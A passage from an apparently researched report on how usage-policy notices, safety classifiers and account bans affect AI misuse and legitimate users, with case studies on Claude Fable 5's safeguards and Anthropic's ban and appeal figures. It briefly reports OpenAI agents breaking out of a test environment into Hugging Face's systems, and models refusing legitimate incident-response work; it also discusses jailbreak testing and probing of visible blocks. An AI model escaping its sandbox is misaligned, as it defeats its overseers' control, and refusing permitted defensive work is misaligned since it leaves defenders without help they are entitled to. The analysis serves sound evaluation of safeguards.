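A provider can also show a rule just before the user acts. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) tested this on r/science, a Reddit discussion forum with about 13 million subscribers. Over 29 days in 2016, the experiment displayed the rules at the top of a randomly chosen share of 2,190 discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed the kinds of comment that would lead to removal and added that the forum's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

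Matias's own summary, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016), reports that the message raised the share of rule-following comments among newcomers by 8 percentage points. The message also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%, so it does not seem to have deterred them. The moderators had arranged not to see which discussions displayed the message, so they probably did not just judge those discussions more leniently.

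In the month before the trial, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, a discussion that drew 100 such comments without the message would have 52 removed. With the message, it would draw 170, and moderators would remove 44% of them, or about 75. The number of bad comments would rise even though their share fell, and Matias acknowledges that total removals may have increased. The experiment also could not show whether individuals behaved better or better-behaved people joined in. An AI provider that measured only the share of requests that break its rules could mistake an influx of legitimate users for a reduction in misuse.

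Researchers in Australia have tested warnings on people who were closer to breaking the law. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, ran a men's fitness website that carried advertisements for a fake pornography site. The fake site offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some people who clicked an advertisement went straight to the fake site's landing page. Others first saw a full-screen warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18, either as text alone or with an animation of a man being arrested. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

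| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the landing page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter the site | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The text warning reduced attempts to enter by 28% and the animated version by 37%, compared with no warning. The odds of giving up were about twice as high with the text (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2) and 2.5 times as high with the animation (1.5 to 3.9). The difference between the two warnings may be due to chance. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* describes an earlier trial of 419 people, in which Prichard, Wortley and colleagues advertised "barely legal" pornography instead. Without a warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with about 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law. CrimeSolutions, a US government database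 of crime-prevention research, rates the warnings as effective based on these trials.

The trial is better evidence of deterrence than a survey could be, because it recorded what people did when they believed they were alone. But people who saw a warning also had to click past an extra page, and some visitors will leave any site that interrupts them. A control group shown an equally intrusive but neutral page would have separated the effect of the warning's words from that of the interruption. The trial also measured attempts to enter a site, not uploads of illegal images, and people who turned back could have looked for something similar elsewhere.

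The text warning probably deterred mainly the least committed visitors. Among people who clicked past it and reached the landing page, 78% tried to enter, compared with 64% of those who reached the page without a warning.

Some of those visitors probably had no illegal intentions. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people who were merely curious about the pornography worry that the site was illegal. They count this as a benefit because it kept people away from a risky place. But a stern notice from an AI provider could similarly lead a nurse to abandon a legitimate question about poisons, a harm much like that of a classifier's false positive.

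### A warning on a live service

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users whose search terms suggested an interest in sexual images of children. In March 2022, it added a simple chatbot that referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous counselling service. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that took part in the project, says that searches for any of more than 28,000 banned terms trigger the warning. The project therefore tested a warning attached to a keyword filter.

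*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of data on about 2.18 million browsing sessions in which a warning appeared. Almost 82% of these sessions had only one warning. They averaged about 25 searches each, so many users kept using the site without triggering another warning. In 5,637 sessions, users continued to make forbidden searches despite repeated warnings.

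The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from about 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot's introduction. It rose to 0.088% in July 2023, after the operators had switched the chatbot off. The rise makes it more plausible that the chatbot had some effect, although the operators had also changed the wording of the warning in the preceding two months.

The evaluation gives much weaker evidence than the randomised trials. It had no control group and no data from before the first warning, so it cannot show how much effect the warning had. It counted sessions rather than people, so someone who used a second device or a private window would appear as a new visitor. People who stopped may have moved to another website, or may have learned only that the search was useless. Some banned terms were ambiguous, and anyone who had used one innocently would have had no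 reason to search for it again.

The response to the chatbot weakened over time, most noticeably after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to the message. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for more information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. A few people who contacted the helpline had panicked after a single warning and feared arrest. A warning is milder than a ban, but it can still distress people who have done nothing wrong.

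### Information, norms and threats

The r/science message informed newcomers of the rules, signalled a norm and threatened removal, so its effect could have come from any of the three. The Australian warnings likewise stated the law and implied that breaking it was risky. In the earlier trial, messages about police monitoring and criminal law had much the same effect, and in the later one, adding an animation of an arrest had no clear benefit. These comparisons cannot show whether people learned something new or became afraid.

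Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried to separate people's motives for obeying rules in online experiments with 14,034 participants. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their payment fell, and were instructed to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half of the money. In the basic version, breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty, yet 55% to 70% of participants waited. Later versions added further reasons to comply.

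| Condition | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 55% |
| Breaking the rule also cancels a $1 donation to charity | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% risk of losing all the money | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% risk of losing all the money | 78% |

A 10% risk of punishment added almost nothing to compliance, probably because breaking the rule still paid better on average. When the risk was 90%, following the rule paid better, and compliance rose by 16 percentage points. If AI users respond similarly, the threat of a ban will do little unless they expect the provider to catch them. Good classifiers and reviewers can make that threat more credible, so part of a usage policy's deterrent effect may depend on them.

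Other people's behaviour also affected compliance. When participants watched recordings of two or more others, a single rule-breaker in the group reduced compliance by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 77%, while seeing everyone obey raised it only slightly. Publicity about how easily other people get past a model's safeguards could therefore make users less likely to follow a usage policy, even those who would never have looked for a jailbreak.

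In a separate test, Gächter and colleagues asked people what they would do if various shares of others followed the rule. One in five said they would follow it whatever others did, while about a third said they would always break it. Compliance was 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how much money the rule would cost them, compared with 70% without the questions. Wording alone may have less influence on people who clearly understand what they would gain by breaking a rule. However, the rule was arbitrary and the stakes were small, so these percentages are a poor basis for predicting how many fraudsters would obey a policy.

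An appeal to norms may fail when it isn't backed by an enforced rule. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people as they entered a simulated social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, while others appealed to empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message, by contrast, named specific offences and appeared where moderators removed comments. The two studies also differed in setting and in what they measured, so the threat of removal is only one possible reason for the different results.

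### Which AI users resemble the people studied

Careless and curious AI users resemble the people in these experiments. A student who does not realise that a task is forbidden is like a newcomer to r/science, and someone who tries a forbidden prompt to see what happens is like a visitor who clicks on a dubious advertisement. A short notice at the moment of the request could plausibly stop some of them, and would probably do more than a policy they accepted unread months earlier.

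A determined misuser has less in common with the people in these experiments. The visitors to the fitness website came across the advertisement by chance, whereas a person who wants help with fraud has to form a plan and type out the request. That person already knows the conduct is forbidden and may be able to use another model. The closest equivalents in the experiments are the people who clicked past the warning or kept searching after many warnings. A notice that appears only when a classifier flags a request can also help an attacker by revealing which wording the classifier recognises.

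The earlier example of combined safeguards assumed that a policy prevents 30% of harmful exchanges. If attempts to enter a fake website are a reasonable guide to AI misuse, warnings like the Australian ones would prevent roughly 30% to 40%. A policy that appears only in the terms of service would probably prevent fewer.

Defenders of written rules can reasonably argue that most violations may come from careless and curious users, in which case a cheap notice could prevent more violations than an expensive classifier for weapons research, which covers only one subject. But a reduction in violations need not mean a similar reduction in harm. Suppose that careless and curious users commit 900 of every 1,000 violations, and that determined misusers commit the other 100, which do 50 times as much harm per violation on average. A notice that prevented a third of the careless and curious users'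 violations and none of the determined misusers' would reduce violations by 30% but total harm by only about 5%.

Providers hold some of the data needed to test whether written rules and warnings change behaviour. They could count how many violations come from accounts that break the rules once and how many come from accounts that persist, and have reviewers rate the severity of each violation. Ban counts are unsuitable for this because they omit users who stopped before the provider acted.

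A provider could also run a more detailed version of the randomised trial suggested earlier. When the system flagged a request, a third of users would see a notice stating the rule, a third would see an equally intrusive notice that did not mention it, and the rest would see nothing. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of any effect came from the interruption. The provider could then separate the three mechanisms by testing different notices that state the rule, describe what other users do, or give the chance of a ban.

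Such a trial would not need to be large. If 20% of flagged users normally broke the rules again within a month and the notice reduced this to 15%, a trial with two groups of about 900 users each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But at the 1.9% precision calculated earlier for a rare kind of misuse, only about 17 of 900 flagged users would be misusers, so the trial would mostly measure how legitimate users react to a warning. A provider would do better to start with a common violation such as spam, or to include only users whose flags a reviewer had confirmed.

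An experiment comparing notices shown to different groups of users would need a measure of success other than the number of later flags. A user who learns to phrase requests so that the classifier misses them would seem to have stopped misusing the service, so reviewers would have to read a sample of unflagged exchanges from every group without knowing which notice each user had seen. Users who moved to a competitor would seem to have stopped too. The browser extension in *Safety Nudges* worked with both ChatGPT and Claude, and a similar tool could follow volunteers from one service to the other, but few serious misusers would agree to install it.

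## Classifiers in use: wrongful blocks, missed misuse and retuning

Red teamers try to defeat a classifier, but most people on a live service have ordinary questions. There is an unusually detailed public record of how classifiers affect such users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic had planned not to offer a model this capable to everyone until those safeguards were strong enough.

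Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model to copy Claude's abilities. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. On the developer API, the request fails and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. A wrongful flag could therefore give a student using the app a slightly weaker answer, but stop a company's automated program if it runs without a fallback.

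### Four categories of cyber use and a safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests are dual use, meaning they are useful to both attackers and defenders. In a post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
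| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw); finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
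| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The categories depend on the task, not on who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly perform some tasks in the first category, but blocks those tasks because of the harm they could cause. It also acknowledges that in the second category, only the user's identity and authority separate legitimate work from an attack. Because a classifier cannot determine either from the text, it blocks the hired security tester along with the extortionist. Blocking the tester is a false positive as defined earlier, because the request is legitimate, but it is also what Anthropic intended.

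These classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or the automated copying of websites, although separate classifiers cover some of these. A low rate of missed cyberattacks would therefore be poor evidence of how much fraud gets through.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, which accompanied the model's return after a government-ordered suspension, the company gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through.

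ExploitBench tests undisguised attacks by having a model write exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to the system card, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 test runs, a miss rate of 0.7%. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, and the miss rate doesn't measure how much useful work the model did before then.

Results were more mixed when people disguised their requests. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside partner tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But resistance to published techniques was a poor guide to resistance against experts, since red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers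 to single questions about offensive hacking.

### Fewer than 5% of sessions, but every school biology question

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An unsigned study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seems at first to contradict this. It tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general test that Sharma and colleagues also used, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

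| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which senses detect chemicals. The authors had expected the classifier to flag virology questions, so the total of 43 somewhat overstates the number of surprising blocks. Excluding those questions, the safeguards blocked 32 of 105, or 30%.

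The sample is small, and the authors took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of choosing at random. If those 15 were typical of high-school biology, the true block rate could be as low as about 78%. None of the 15 mathematics questions was blocked, but the true rate there could still be as high as about 22%, though this is unlikely because none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked. The main finding, that the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology, is uncertain because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The authors tested one configuration at a single point in time and warn that Anthropic could change the classifier without changing the model.

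Both figures can be right, because most people do not use Fable 5 for biology. Suppose that 3,000 of every 100,000 sessions concern biology or chemistry and that 90% of them trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The total would be about 3,670 sessions, or 3.7%. Anthropic could then truthfully report a figure under 5% even though users lost access to the model they had chosen in 90% of biology and chemistry sessions.

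The two figures also count different things. A session can contain many requests, but it counts once whether one or all of them trigger a fallback. Anthropic's figure includes correct flags as well as wrongful ones, so it is not a false positive rate. It also cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because they counted flagged traffic rather than sessions and tested a system that covered a much narrower subject.

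Anthropic had announced at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, so a classifier that blocks a question about giraffes has applied the rule correctly. The unsigned study describes the biology blocks as a misfire, but any fault lies in the breadth of the rule. The results for computer security also fit Anthropic's categories, which list education and professional certification as benign.

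### The August rewrite of the biology classifier

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer confident that this was enough for Fable 5, because the model was better at practical scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research. Such research can be hard to distinguish from medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

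In June, Anthropic chose to release the model at once with almost all biology blocked, rather than hold it back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This gave programmers and lawyers immediate access but left biologists unable to use the model for most of their work.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own testing. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients.

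Much of this improvement began with a change to the written constitution. Anthropic also says the retrained classifier better recognizes subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions, but those differences had to be in the constitution before the classifier could learn them. For classifiers like this one, careful drafting can matter as much to ordinary users as better software.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate for either the old classifier or the new one. The miss rate cannot be worked out from the 85% figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old classifier sent 10,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, 20 of them harmful, and that the new one sends 1,500. If those 1,500 still include all 20 harmful requests, the update has removed 8,500 wrongful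 blocks a day without increasing misuse. If they include only 14, six harmful requests a day now reach Fable 5.

Fallbacks would drop by 85% in both cases. Precision would rise from 0.2% to 1.3% in the first and to 0.9% in the second, so readers could not detect the six misses even from a published precision figure. The drop in fallbacks also doesn't show that the update let more misuse through, since most of the newly permitted questions may be like the one about giraffes, which a classifier can stop blocking at almost no risk.

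### What changed in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the new model would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. This is probably the same reduction as in August, measured from Fable 5's launch, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

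Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of this to a new rule that lets people use the model to find flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have access only to that form. They also block the writing of exploits.

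A provider can therefore reduce false positives by changing what it permits, without making its classifier more accurate. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a week, 300 of which are searches for flaws in source code. Permitting such searches would remove 30% of the wrongful blocks even if the classifier judged everything else as before. The affected users benefit just as much as they would from a more accurate classifier, but anyone assessing whether the technology has improved would need to separate the effects of policy changes from those of classifier improvements, and Anthropic does not report them separately.

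The system card describes tests for both missed misuse and wrongful blocks. On a set of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached or nearly reached the maximum possible recall. To test for wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did.

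Sonnet 5's more permissive safeguards blocked less of the defensive work but also missed some of the harmful searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. Missing a harmful request matters more when the model is better at hacking, so it makes sense to accept more wrongful blocks on such a model.

One of these tests, the comparison on finding flaws, may make the classifiers look better than they are. Anthropic drew its examples from traffic that linear probes had picked out, and the first stage of Fable 5.1's safeguard is also a linear probe. Such a sample would rarely include harmful requests that probes tend to miss. The grader was a language model, which adds the problem of shared errors that Kim and colleagues described.

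Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. The testers never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaches, but Anthropic found that its policy permitted all of them, ten of which were requests for defensive or educational material. The result illustrates Glukhov and colleagues' argument about harmful projects made from harmless parts. A classifier can apply its policy correctly to every request and still allow some that help with steps in an attack, and none of those would count as a miss.

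### Hidden safeguards for AI development

Another of Fable 5's classifiers looks for requests that would help someone build frontier AI models, for example by designing the computer systems that train them. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company added the classifier because, it argued, this would also restrain the people most willing to break those terms.

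At launch, users could not see this safeguard at work. Anthropic later revised the system card, but two commentaries preserve parts of the original. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about limiting Claude's effectiveness on such requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes another that describes methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal states. Claude would still appear to help, but its answers would be worse. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

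Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports complaints from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic as well as from its regular opponents. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the policy would not achieve its own aim. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted the company with the best model to stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access, because he thought the frontier would stop advancing only under those conditions.

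Anthropic apologised the day after launch and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust. A spokesperson warned that people might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers.

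Making the safeguard visible required blocking a wider range of requests, because attackers can learn from visible blocks. Someone who sees a block can reword the request until it passes, and each attempt reveals a little more about where the boundary lies. A provider can make this harder by also blocking requests similar to the forbidden ones, but this affects more legitimate users. If the safeguard secretly weakens the answer instead, an attacker gets no such signal, and the provider can target forbidden requests more precisely. Anthropic has not published how much wider the blocked range had to be.

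However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim of very few false positives. A cancer researcher whose request resembled frontier AI development would have received a poor answer and probably blamed the model. Nobody could have repeated the exam-question study on this safeguard, because the answers showed no sign of interference. A visible safeguard with more wrongful blocks may still serve users better than a hidden one with fewer, because users who know they were blocked can complain or use another model. Willison welcomed the change for making the safeguard visible, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

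### Filters during a security incident

Wrongful blocks can be more serious when the user is responding to an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety classifiers for the test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to reconstruct the break-in, their usual model refused to help.

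*The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses this case to argue that safeguards designed for the general public obstruct defenders. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), names David Bianco as the Talos article's author and adds details from Hugging Face's account. Claude Opus and Fable declined a large part of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit much like using it. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. According to Cisco Talos, the switch delayed the response.

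Anthropic's published categories list incident response and the study of malware as benign, so by its own standard at least some of these refusals were probably mistakes. Others may have involved exploits, which Anthropic blocks deliberately. The two articles do not distinguish blocks by a classifier from refusals by the model. They also describe the same incident, so they count as one case.

Bianco points out that attackers avoid this problem because they can choose a model with few restrictions. He also argues that commercial models' better reasoning once made their restrictions worth tolerating, but that open models have closed most of that gap. If he is right, a classifier on a commercial model prevents less misuse than its recall suggests, since some of the people it stops will find similar help elsewhere. Defenders would also lose little by switching, provided they had an alternative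 ready before the emergency. Hugging Face could switch quickly because running models is its business, but a hospital's security team probably could not.

Bianco proposes, among other things, a gateway that detects a refusal and automatically sends the request to a less restricted model that the organisation controls. By contrast, Anthropic's fallback sends flagged requests to a less capable model. Bianco also advises security teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. His article gives no such rate, and one incident cannot show whether refusals of defensive work are common. If enough teams followed his advice, their results could provide an independent estimate of false positives on real security work. Current estimates come mainly from the companies that build the classifiers.

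### Why misses are harder to count than wrongful blocks

All of the complaints about Fable 5 concerned blocked or weakened answers. A user whose harmless request fails knows that it was harmless and usually sees a notice. Users can estimate how often this happens by running a set of 120 exam questions. Someone who gets past a classifier to misuse the model has good reason not to report it, and a provider that did not recognise the request may never find out.

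Finding misses also takes much more work than finding wrongful flags. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier misses five of the 100 harmful ones. Reviewers who read unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 2 million to find one miss. If they read 100 flagged exchanges at the lower false positive rate, they would find about 98 wrongful flags. A provider can narrow the search by having another classifier select suspicious exchanges, but that classifier may miss the same harmful ones.

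Anthropic requires all Fable 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. Reviewers may then discover misuse that the classifiers missed, but they still need something to prompt the search, such as a newly reported jailbreak or a victim's complaint.

Social media platforms are in a somewhat better position, because other people can usually see a harmful post that escapes the filters and report it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. Platforms must also publish how many moderation decisions they reverse after complaints. An error rate based on reversed removals would leave out harmful posts that nobody reported and wrongful removals that nobody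 contested. A harmful chatbot answer normally has only one reader, so chatbot providers largely lack even the incomplete check on misses that reports from other users provide.

The imbalance in the evidence could push providers towards looser settings. Customers immediately notice and welcome fewer wrongful blocks, but an increase in missed misuse may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's August and September changes both made its safeguards less intrusive. It promoted the first by citing the drop in biology fallbacks and the second by citing the drop in false positives. Its cautious launch settings show that fear of a rare disaster can outweigh this pressure, at least for a time.

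Wrongful blocks are undercounted too, because some users give up without complaining and others may assume they did break a rule. Security professionals and AI researchers are better able than most users to publicise their complaints, so their difficulties may get more attention than those of, say, school pupils.

Whenever a provider retunes a classifier, it could correct much of the imbalance by testing the old and new versions on the same harmful and harmless requests and publishing both error rates. The test would show whether a version that reduced fallbacks by 85% also missed more misuse of known kinds, though not how many real misusers get through.

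## Usage policies in practice: contents, enforcement records and surveys

Usage policies have no equivalent of a classifier's error tests, so most evidence about them comes from their wording, providers' records of bans and appeals, and the rare cases in which someone could detect violations.

### What the policies prohibit

Klyman went line by line through the 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 different prohibited uses. All 30 banned content that breaks the law, but they varied a great deal in what else they explicitly mentioned.

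| Prohibited use | Policies that mention it, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Promotion of eating disorders | 4 |

The nine policies that did not mention harm to children still covered child sexual abuse material through their general bans on illegal content. Differences between policies matter more for conduct that is usually legal. Nine startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

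Anthropic's policy listed 69 of the 127 uses, the most of any developer. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates listed six, the fewest. These counts measure detail more than strictness, because Klyman recorded a use only where the wording was nearly identical. A single sentence banning illegal content can cover dozens of uses without adding any to the count.

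Klyman also calculated how similar each pair of policies was:

agreement = (uses that both policies list + uses that neither lists) / 127

This measure makes short policies look alike. TII listed six uses and Together, another developer, listed seven, so their policies would score 0.90 even with no uses in common, because they would differ on only 13. Low scores are more informative. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against Meta's, which listed 44 uses, so the two differed on at least 51 uses. At least 13 of the uses on Meta's list were missing from Anthropic's, which was longer.

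Such differences are a problem for cloud companies like Amazon Web Services, which sells access to both developers' models and would have to enforce a separate policy for each. Klyman found little evidence that they had built the tools to do this. Cloud companies could apply the strictest rule in each category to every model, but that would block work that some developers allow.

Many of the rules protect the developer's business. Twenty-two of the 30 policies banned customers from training other models on the developer's outputs or building a competing service. Developers record a startup that breaks such a rule as a misuser, along with fraudsters and extortionists.

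A broad clause can also forbid useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating heavy machinery where there was a risk of injury, but didn't define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that the ban could cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Bans on drug-related content could affect charities that help drug users stay safe.

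### From detection to appeal

As of 2024, few governments required providers to enforce their usage policies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act required providers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them, while China's rules required providers to act against illegal use, for instance by warning users or suspending their service.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of classifiers, each a Claude model that looks for one type of violation during the conversation. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the same law describes automated checks on shared conversations and on customised versions of ChatGPT. It also mentions human investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams.

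Both companies compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), but it cannot find images that nobody has catalogued. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced another 2,018 (13%).

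Providers also rely on reports from the public, but this channel may be weak. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's web form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read some of the reports without replying. The reports also concerned the chatbot's answers, and a report about another user's conduct, such as fraud, might have received more attention.

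The next step is usually human review. At OpenAI, trained staff typically confirm the individual violations that can lead to a user losing their account. An automated system records each account's violations and sends warnings that the user may be banned. If the violations continue, OpenAI may cut off the service concerned or close the account. For the worst violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, it can close the account immediately.

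A banned user can usually appeal. OpenAI says a person reviews each appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. The document lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location.

The Digital Services Act requires indicators of accuracy. Under that heading, OpenAI's 2024 report describes how experts check the reviewers' work and reports a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test that combined precision and recall. It does not give the share of account closures that were mistaken. Other developers disclosed even less at the time. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed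 whether they explained their decisions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI.

### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic has published figures for bans and appeals every six months. The table combines its latest figures with those from its February 2025 and January 2026 reports. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's disclosures.

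| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its August 2025 report.

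OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and several hundred government requests for data, but no total for bans or appeals. Its threat reports describe selected cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a threat report in which OpenAI announced bans on accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement.

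OpenAI also publishes spreadsheets of its enforcement actions in the EU, but these do not show how many people were banned. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that a single piece of content can lead to several actions, each counted separately. OpenAI also files warnings under suspensions of service, so the total for suspensions would include users who never lost access.

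Anthropic granted 10.6% of appeals, but this is not its false positive rate, which would be the share of legitimate users it bans. Most banned users never appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. For example, a student who loses a year of saved conversations has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with a thousand accounts will probably open new ones instead.

Even if the staff who review appeals are always right, the 42,000 overturned bans could correspond to very different numbers of wrongful bans. If half of all wrongly banned users appealed, there would have been 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If one in ten appealed, there would have been 420,000, or 3.7%. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of legitimate accounts. If there were 100 million, 420,000 wrongful bans would give a rate of 0.42%.

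Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, and they may reverse some bans to give users who did break a rule a second chance. The success rate can change for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of bans. It roughly tripled between the last two periods in the table. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or more of the wrongly banned users may have learned how to appeal.

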